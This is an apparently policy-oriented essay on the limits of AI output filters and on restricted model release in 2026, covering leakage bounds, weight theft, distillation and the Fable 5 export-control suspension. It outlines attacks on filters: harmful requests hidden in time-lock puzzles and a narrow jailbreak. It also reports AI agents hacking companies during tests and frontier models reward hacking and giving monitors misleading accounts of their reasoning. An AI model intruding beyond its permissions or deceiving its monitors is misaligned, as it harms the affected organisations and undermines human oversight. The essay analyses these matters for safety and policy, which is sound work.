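A person can learn a secret without anyone stating it. Someone planning a surprise party may refuse to give the date but reveal it by answering questions about which evenings are free, when the cake arrives and whether the guest of honour works late on Thursday. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures this kind of leakage and proves that limiting it makes a model less useful.

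Let p₀ be the probability that the person asking gives to the correct answer before the conversation, and p₁ the probability afterwards. For a question with one correct answer, the leakage is

L = p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀)

A rise from 25% to 90% gives a leakage of about 1.15, while a rise from 25% to 30% gives about 0.05. The first factor keeps the measure from exaggerating small probabilities. Rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the second counts for a hundredth as much because the person is still almost sure to be wrong.

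If a filter keeps the expected leakage of each answer below ε, k answers can leak up to kε, plus more when the answers reveal more together than separately. A company that wants to limit the total therefore has to set a much lower limit for each answer. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple way to do this by having the service sometimes return a blank. The share of questions it answers is ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing answer it could give.

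Suppose the most revealing answer leaks 0.5 and the company will tolerate a total of 1. If we ignore the extra leakage from combining answers, the results are as follows.

| Answers an attacker can request | Leakage allowed per answer | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2% |

Honest users lose in the same proportion, because the service can't distinguish them from the attacker. A better method than random blanks would leave more answers intact, but Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper limit on what honest users can learn under any method that bounds leakage in this way. The limit is tightest for people whose questions are close to the forbidden ones, so a toxicologist might find the service useless while a poet notices no difference. This is roughly what happened when Anthropic set a wide safety margin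 for biology in Fable 5.

The guarantee requires the company to know which questions are forbidden and what attackers already believe. Because it covers the worst case, real attackers may learn far less from each answer than the bound allows. The filter in the theorem has no memory of earlier conversations. A company that could reliably link a person's conversations could use the leakage allowance where it mattered and answer most questions in full. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt filters that treat each conversation separately, but a weaker reason to doubt a service that can link them.

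### Filters weaker than the model

Developers want a filter to use much less computation than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines what such a filter misses.

Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set and slow to solve. The setter chooses two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n. The puzzle is to start with a number r, square it t times and find the remainder on division by n:

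r^(2^t) mod n

If p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 33. A solver who knows only n starts with 2 and squares ten times, taking the remainder on division by 33 each time, to reach 16. The setter, who knows p and q, can work out that (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20 and replace the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, with its remainder on division by 20, which is 4. Then 2^4 gives 16 at once. With primes hundreds of digits long, this shortcut is still quick, while the setter can make the squaring take as long as they like. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

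In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request behind such a puzzle and disguises the result as an ordinary prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, so it finds the request and carries it out. A filter that must run much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve it, so it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. Ball and colleagues assume that the puzzles are slow to solve, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. They also assume that innocent prompts vary a lot and that the filter has no access to the model's inner workings.

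The proof's main weakness is that it needs a special model, built to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and carry out whatever it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that other weaknesses that once looked contrived later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million in a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show how likely a commercial model is to behave this way. The theorem shows that fast prompt filters can't protect every possible model, but leaves open whether they can protect any particular one. It matters most to someone guarding a model they don't trust and can't inspect.

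A second theorem covers filters on answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. It depends mainly on its assumption about harm. Neither the model nor the filter has access to the test that decides whether an answer is harmful, and Ball and colleagues choose a standard of harm that fits the model they built for the proof. They accept that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. Their realistic example is a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. Detecting that harm might require understanding the business as well as the plan's author does.

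Neither theorem rules out a filter that uses the model's internal state. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises separate guard models because they examine only inputs and outputs, and so miss a rich source of evidence about what the model is doing. Anthropic's probe already uses some of that evidence, which is consistent with Ball's group's conclusion that judgement can't be left entirely to something outside the model. Such a filter still isn't guaranteed to work. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues warned that it could be hard to establish that methods based on a model's internal state are reliable.

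The proofs rule out a general guarantee that a filter will never fail, which developers such as Anthropic don't offer. They add little to the evidence from measured failure rates that a given service is dangerous. They are more useful for deciding where to put safeguards, because they give developers reason to watch actions, look inside the model and know who the users are, rather than only judge each text in isolation.

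### When the advice is the dangerous product

Years before there were capable chatbots, philosophers asked whether an AI that only answered questions, which they called an oracle, would be safe. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways of controlling an oracle far more intelligent than people. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. It may be able to persuade people to do things it can't do itself, such as opening a door.

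A chatbot behind a filter is an oracle whose answers somebody checks. This may not be enough, because people consult an expert when they can't work out the answer themselves. The more an answer exceeds the reader's understanding, the more useful it may be, and the harder it is for the reader or a filter to check. People who follow such advice anyway can do harm that neither they nor the filter foresaw.

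*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that restricting an AI to talking may not make it safe. It considers a proposal to use a very persuasive AI to talk politicians into banning dangerous AI. People can already make ordinary arguments for a ban, so the AI would be needed only if those were not enough. It would then have to predict in detail how politicians would react and steer them towards a conclusion they would otherwise resist. On this view, an AI that can do that has general abilities it could use for other ends, just as one trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

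The supplement considers a safer-sounding alternative, an AI that only writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Narrowing an AI's task reduces how much it can change the world, and the supplement objects that nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop other developers from building something dangerous.

Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments suggest that the link between harmless tasks and dangerous abilities is looser than this, at least for now. Much of the AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from producing many factual claims quickly, which doesn't require a detailed model of the listener's mind. But the supplement is about an AI that could convince almost anyone of almost anything, and the experiments are only weak evidence of what that would require.

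Other AI systems can also use a language model's advice. *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that language models without goals of their own could make later agents more dangerous, because an agent with goals could get plans and forecasts from them even if it planned poorly itself. The essay tentatively suggests speeding up work on agents and slowing work on planning models, so that less planning ability is available when dangerous agents arrive. One commenter objected that nobody should advance towards dangerous AI and expect everyone else to stop when they do. Another preferred banning agents that pursue goals relentlessly and building useful systems around language models instead.

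The essay's assumption that the leading models were not very agentic is out of date. Developers now run these models as agents, so fewer agents need a separate planner. The argument still matters for an agent built on a weaker, freely available model, which could send its planning questions to a stronger model behind a filter. The filter would receive requests much like those of any business customer.

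Whether advice is harmful often depends on facts about the people involved. Suppose a man wants his uncle to change his will, and asks a model to help him write a letter every week. The letters are affectionate and every sentence is true, but they mention that the uncle's daughter hasn't visited since March and leave out that she is in hospital. The persuasion is harmful because the uncle doesn't know what the letters omit or what they are for, and the filter doesn't have this information either. Similarly, a plan for emptying a warehouse overnight reads the same whether or not the person asking for it owns the stock.

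In both cases, somebody still has to act on the advice, and other people may stand in the way. A careful lawyer will see the uncle alone before changing the will, and the warehouse may have a guard. Society has always relied on such checks because it never had a way to screen bad advice from human experts. These checks work less well when one service can write to thousands of people like the uncle in a week, or when the act is as small as an employee sharing a password. Harmful advice will get past any filter that judges only the text, but most of it will do only local damage. The exceptions are advice that reaches somebody with unusual power and plans that software can carry out without going through a person.

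### Ways round the filter

An API filter inspects what customers send and receive. The company's own staff and agents can use the model without the filter, and often do so before release. No customer was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a better filter on OpenAI's public service would not have prevented the break-in.

A company can monitor its own use of a model, but OpenAI's slow response to the Hugging Face break-in shows that such monitoring can also fail. Withholding a model from the public may even increase the danger, because fewer outsiders will find its faults while the company keeps using it.

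Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filter, but the weights are so large that limiting outgoing data can slow the theft. Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its models' weights when it introduced its ASL-3 standard in May 2025. If a model's weights filled one terabyte and only 10 gigabytes could leave in a day, copying them would take 100 days, which would give staff time to notice.

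Such limits work less well against sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. The case shows that an insider could remove valuable secrets from a large and well-defended company, but not that he could have taken a model, because model weights are far larger than the documents he copied.

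A model's weights can be stolen whether or not the public can use the model, so the risk of theft is mainly a reason to improve security, or not to build the model. Public release may add some risk, because serving many customers means putting the weights on more machines, sometimes in other companies' data centres. A developer could reduce that extra risk by keeping the model on fewer, better-guarded machines and accepting fewer customers.

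Distillation, by contrast, does depend on release. Someone collects a very large number of a model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The copy does not come with the original's filter, and its owner might not train it to refuse anything. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average of roughly 670 exchanges per account may not look unusual for a busy programmer.

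A perfect content filter would allow nearly all the exchanges used to copy a model, because the copier mainly wants good answers to ordinary questions about programming and reasoning. The copy can't learn forbidden knowledge from answers the filter blocks, but it can still learn general programming and planning skills, which its owner can put to other uses. How much skill the copiers gained is uncertain. Anthropic was describing its competitors, and it did not show how much of their models' ability came from Claude rather than from their own research.

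Developers can limit how much each customer uses and look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and Fable 5 has a classifier to detect attempts to copy it. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but they can't rule it out, because answers that customers will pay for are usually also good enough to train another model on.

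## Restricted release: the options between a filtered API and no release

Premise 5 is that the harm a filter fails to prevent outweighs the benefit of release. Someone may accept this for a public API but reject it for a narrower form of release. AI companies and the US government tried several narrower forms in 2026.

### The release decisions of 2026

In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too powerful for a broad release and wanted those companies to have time to strengthen their defences. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) describes this programme, Project Glasswing. Google also restricted access at first when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Freedom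 Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google rolled out between mid-October and 18 November, so the restriction did not delay the rest of the family for long.

A developer can also offer a model in two versions, one filtered for the public and one less restricted for approved users. Anthropic did this in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5's safeguards sent requests to the older Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Winsome Marketing, so most people could use the model almost as if it had no filter. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced requests about computer attacks, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

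Under this arrangement, the public version still has dangerous abilities behind its filter, so a universal jailbreak could give an attacker much of what the approved users have. If only approved customers can use a model, an attacker has to deceive whoever approves customers, or steal an account or the weights.

On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the request of the Trump administration, which was vetting new models for cybersecurity risks, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that partners approved by the administration would get a preview of the model before its wider release.

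OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, halting the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Vetting customers would have done little to prevent such behaviour, because an honest customer's agent can also exceed its instructions.

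On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models. He explained that the company's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, while the pause in releases lasts until the classifiers improve. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two decisions, though some news reports merged them.

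| Form of restriction | Decision in 2026 | Who could use the model | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access only | Claude Mythos Preview, April | Companies in Project Glasswing | Anthropic also restricted the next version, Mythos 5 |
| Vetted access only | Gemini 4 Argon, September | A restricted group at first | Google rolled out more Gemini 4 models within weeks |
| Filtered public version and vetted version | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The public for one, approved organisations for the other | A government order led Anthropic to disable both for nearly three weeks |
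| Filtered public version and vetted version | GPT-6 Astra, September | The public, with the full cyber abilities for a few testers | OpenAI halted the rollout of its successor |
| Delay at a government's request | GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Partners approved by the administration | OpenAI planned wider access after the preview |
| No release | GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI kept working on unauthorised behaviour |
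| Pause in general releases | New Anthropic frontier models, November | Not the general public | Anthropic moved staff to safety work |

Amodei called the delays costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. The company had been public for only 11 days, so the jump is weak evidence that holding models back costs little.

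### The Fable 5 suspension

Fable 5 became available to the public on 9 June. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have bypassed the safeguards with a prompt. Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

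On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains.

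The order was an "Is Informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the order's main legal basis is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger, and that officials had described only a possible narrow jailbreak. The Amazon researchers' report, which had prompted the order, described this jailbreak. In its first statement, Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known.

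That statement did not mention that Fable 5 had produced an exploit in one case, which is more serious than repairing code. But Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. If so, an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, and disabling Fable 5 prevented little harm from this technique.

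Officials could still have had a good reason to act. The report showed that the filter could fail on a security request, and a broader failure would have exposed stronger abilities than older models had. Suppose officials saw a 2% chance that someone would find a broader jailbreak within three weeks and use it to cause $10 billion in damage. The expected loss would be $200 million. If the suspension denied 200 million people a service worth $1 to each of them over those weeks, it would also cost $200 million. If the chance of an attack were 0.2%, the suspension would cost ten times what it saved. The letter gave no details, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had made any such comparison.

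Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to every company would essentially halt all new deployments of frontier models. Earlier testing supports this, since the UK's AI Security Institute had found even universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Someone who accepts premises 4 and 5 could reply that models above the threshold should stay off the market. But a rule that recalls any model with a narrow jailbreak would also recall models too weak to do serious harm. To defend the suspension with that reply, the government would have needed a capability threshold as well as a jailbreak.

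Outside critics focused on the lack of a threshold. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim's objection that the order was not based on any formal testing process or agreed standard for what counts as too dangerous. It also mentions "bad blood" between Anthropic and the government. In March the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the company had sued. A published standard would have made it easier for the government to show that this dispute played no part in its decision.

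The order also drew legal and practical objections. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports doubts about whether the government can use export controls to regulate access to a model. Security experts including Katie Moussouris said the order harmed defenders, according to The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5*. Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. The order barred a British engineer at an American hospital from using Fable 5 but did not bar an American criminal. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now need ways to check users' nationality.

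Anthropic accepted government control in principle, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, on 26 June according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations, although Anthropic was working with the government to expand access.

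In a letter about the decision, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had promised to address security risks proactively and to work with the government on standards for future models. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with the new classifier and sent some routine coding and debugging tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks for review. It offered its severity scale because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is.

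Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that US approval of frontier models has no set process. So although the department's approval sounds like licensing, another developer could copy Anthropic's new classifier and still not know whether its own model would be acceptable.

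The suspension therefore gives little support to premise 5. It showed that a government can get a model withdrawn within hours and obtain better safeguards before its return. But the known jailbreak appears to have given attackers little they could not get from other models, while the withdrawal affected every user.

### Time to repair, and fewer attackers

There are better arguments for withholding a model than the jailbreak that led to this order. One is that a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, so defenders benefit from having it first. Winsome Marketing, citing The Hacker News, reports that approved companies in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws of apparently high or critical severity in important software, and that people had confirmed that severity for 1,094 of them. The gap suggests that human review can be slower than discovery.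 If so, a longer head start would allow more repairs.

The value of a head start depends on how fast those repairs happen. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every 60 days. After t days, the share still open is

2^(−t/60)

The table compares this with slower defenders, who take 180 days to repair half of what remains.

| Head start | Flaws still open, fast repair | Flaws still open, slow repair |
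|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 71% | 89% |
| 90 days | 35% | 71% |
| 180 days | 13% | 50% |
| 360 days | 2% | 25% |

A month's delay therefore achieves fairly little in either case, while six months makes a large difference if defenders work quickly. Real repairs would proceed less evenly, since a cloud company can update its own servers overnight but a factory may keep an old control system for years. Developers also keep writing new software with new flaws, so defenders will still need capable models after the head start ends.

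Anthropic's experience is some evidence that large-scale repair is possible. The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. But Anthropic has unusually skilled staff and ample access to its own models, so a town council's IT department would probably do much worse.

The other main argument for withholding is that fewer people could cause harm. Suppose a public service has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom want to carry out a serious attack, and a filter reduces each attacker's chance of success to 1%. The expected number of successful attacks is ten. Now suppose the developer offers the model without the filter, but only to 10,000 approved people. If each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious, and a malicious user has a 50% chance of success, the expected number is 0.005.

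But outsiders can steal an approved user's account. If attackers steal one in 1,000 of these accounts each year, they get ten. With the same 50% chance of success, they carry out five attacks on average. That is still half as many as with the public service, but most of the advantage of vetting is gone. A developer that removes the filter for approved users therefore needs to protect their accounts at least as carefully as it vets the users.

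Vetting also helps a company respond to misuse. The company knows whom to contact about unusual activity on an account, and an organisation that loses access cannot easily return by signing up with a new email address. These advantages shrink as the number of partners grows. A company can interview each of 50 partners, but with 50,000 it will probably rely on forms and automatic checks.

### What defenders and the public lose

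A public release gives the model to defenders whom nobody thought to include in a restricted release. Large companies can join a programme like Glasswing, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not know the programme exists. The volunteer can still benefit if an approved partner searches that software for flaws and sends a fix. This works less well for custom software, such as a hospital's own appointment system, which outsiders have no reason or permission to examine.

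Withholding the whole model also blocks uses unrelated to its dangerous ability. If 95% of sessions on a filtered service never trigger the filter, withholding the model to stop a few attackers denies it to the users in those sessions too. This is a reason to prefer the two-version arrangement to vetted access alone, provided the filter on the public version is reliable enough given how dangerous the ability is.

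A developer can also keep a model private and share what it produces. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Other people can check and build on a proof without access to the model, so mathematics loses less from this restriction than most fields. The company still decides which problems the model works on, and a small business can't use it for help with its own accounts.

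The main political objection to withholding is about that control. A company that uses a much better model than it sells may gain an advantage in every industry it enters. Approved customers may also gain an advantage over their competitors, which gives the people who approve them a lot of influence. In June the US government was choosing the first users of OpenAI's new model while fighting Anthropic in court. Even an honest official in that position would have trouble proving the choices were impartial.

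Rules about withholding can favour the same companies. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that rules aimed at laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories write them and then keep others out. He also objects that Amodei has written a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam has an interest too, because he runs a company in the same industry, but the objection applies whoever makes it. A rule limited to the largest developers would spare small companies its direct costs, though they would still lose access to any model it kept off the market.

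### How long a head start lasts

Withholding a model achieves less once people can download an equally capable one. The UK's AI Security Institute cited a lag of four to eight months between the two for 2025. With a four-month head start, the fast defenders in the example would leave 25% of flaws open and the slow ones 63%. With eight months, those figures would fall to 6% and 40%.

More recent evidence about the gap is indirect. Amodei says that leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. These figures do not measure the open-weight lag itself, because Chinese companies do not publish the weights of every model and companies elsewhere also publish some.

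New US rules may lengthen the lag. Since 19 November the Commerce Department has restricted overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue existing services.

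Zhipu and Moonshot, which publish leading models, could be among the companies affected. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Both predictions come from anonymous sources, and the department will decide each application separately.

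The effect will also differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. He calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

Withholding a model may lengthen the lag too, because competitors cannot copy a model by collecting its answers if they cannot use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against such copying to slow some Chinese developers' intermediate releases in the near term. He expects limits on computing power to have a major effect on training flagship models. How much copying matters is disputed. OpenAI linked an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning partly to people associated with Moonshot, while Moonshot attributed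 the improvements in its Kimi K3 model to changes in its design.

Critics of restricted release say that open models will catch up anyway. They are probably right, but it may take longer than they expect. A six-month delay can be worthwhile if people use it to repair software. It's worth much less if the danger comes from something nobody can repair, such as people's willingness to believe a persuasive message, because the delay then mostly postpones the harm.

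### Models that stay inside the company

Mills reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. She based the report on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. People at both companies were discussing whether to stop releasing new frontier models to the public and use them only internally, and some thought the companies should stop training new models.

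Mills's sources gave two main reasons for concern. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get its reward by cheating, and a more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat. The most advanced models had also sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. The sources were mostly anonymous, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But their concerns fit what outside testers had seen in GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

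Keeping such a model internal does not address either problem. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Tests at other companies support Anthropic's point. In September Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its ability to attack computers. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Meta's Muse model hacked another company after an outside testing firm's configuration mistake gave it internet access.

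A company that studies a model internally for months before release may also find faults that a short test would miss, which complicates the case for stopping internal use. The company would need to limit what the model can do in the meantime. Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. It is also trying a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier, during which the model may not help with research on more capable successors. The model can help with safety work sooner, once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use.

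Two weeks is a short time to find a rare or well-hidden fault. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic may lengthen its own period over time. A model used mainly to develop its successors may never be released publicly, so a law that applied only to releases would not cover it.

### Who may decide

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave the US government a larger role in AI, but Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* welcomed it only as an incremental step. For Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export law, which lets it act quickly against a named company but was not written for deciding whether the public can safely use a model.

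The EU has more direct power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and ask its developer to reduce a risk, restrict access, or withdraw the model from the market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so the Commission has much less power over a model that an American company uses only internally.

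US states have mostly required AI developers to be transparent. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois based on the idea that developers should disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. These laws help outsiders discover that a company has released a dangerous model, but they do not give regulators a general power to stop the release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company can write one safety document to satisfy the law and use another to make its real decisions. He thinks Anthropic already does this in California.

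After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to publish, by the end of December, a timeline for controls that monitor their models, partly to stop the models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the announcement. The quoted commitments do not give the auditors power to block a release.

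Amodei wants Congress to create that power. In June he proposed that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would assess the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could then block a model with unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He wants the law to limit this power to those four dangers and to guard against political favouritism.

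On 30 November Amodei extended the proposal to cover what companies do before release. They would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies would also need better safeguards each time a model crossed a capability threshold. Amodei said he was open to limits on the computing power used for AI research. He preferred rules that hold back training and deployment until safeguards catch up, because such rules reward companies for making models safer.

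His proposals would remove one of the strongest reasons a company has for releasing a risky model, the fear that a competitor will release one first. They would also give regulators the difficult job of judging models that can recognise when they are being tested, using evidence that comes largely from the developers. Mowshowitz supports testing and embedded evaluators, but says that nobody has explained how to give the tests real force and that companies have not yet given their evaluators all the access they promised.

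Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics think they are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a general ban or pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on the same day by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

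Congress could act on any of these ideas next year. Democrats take control of both houses in January (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), and their leader in the House has called AI regulation a top priority. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules.
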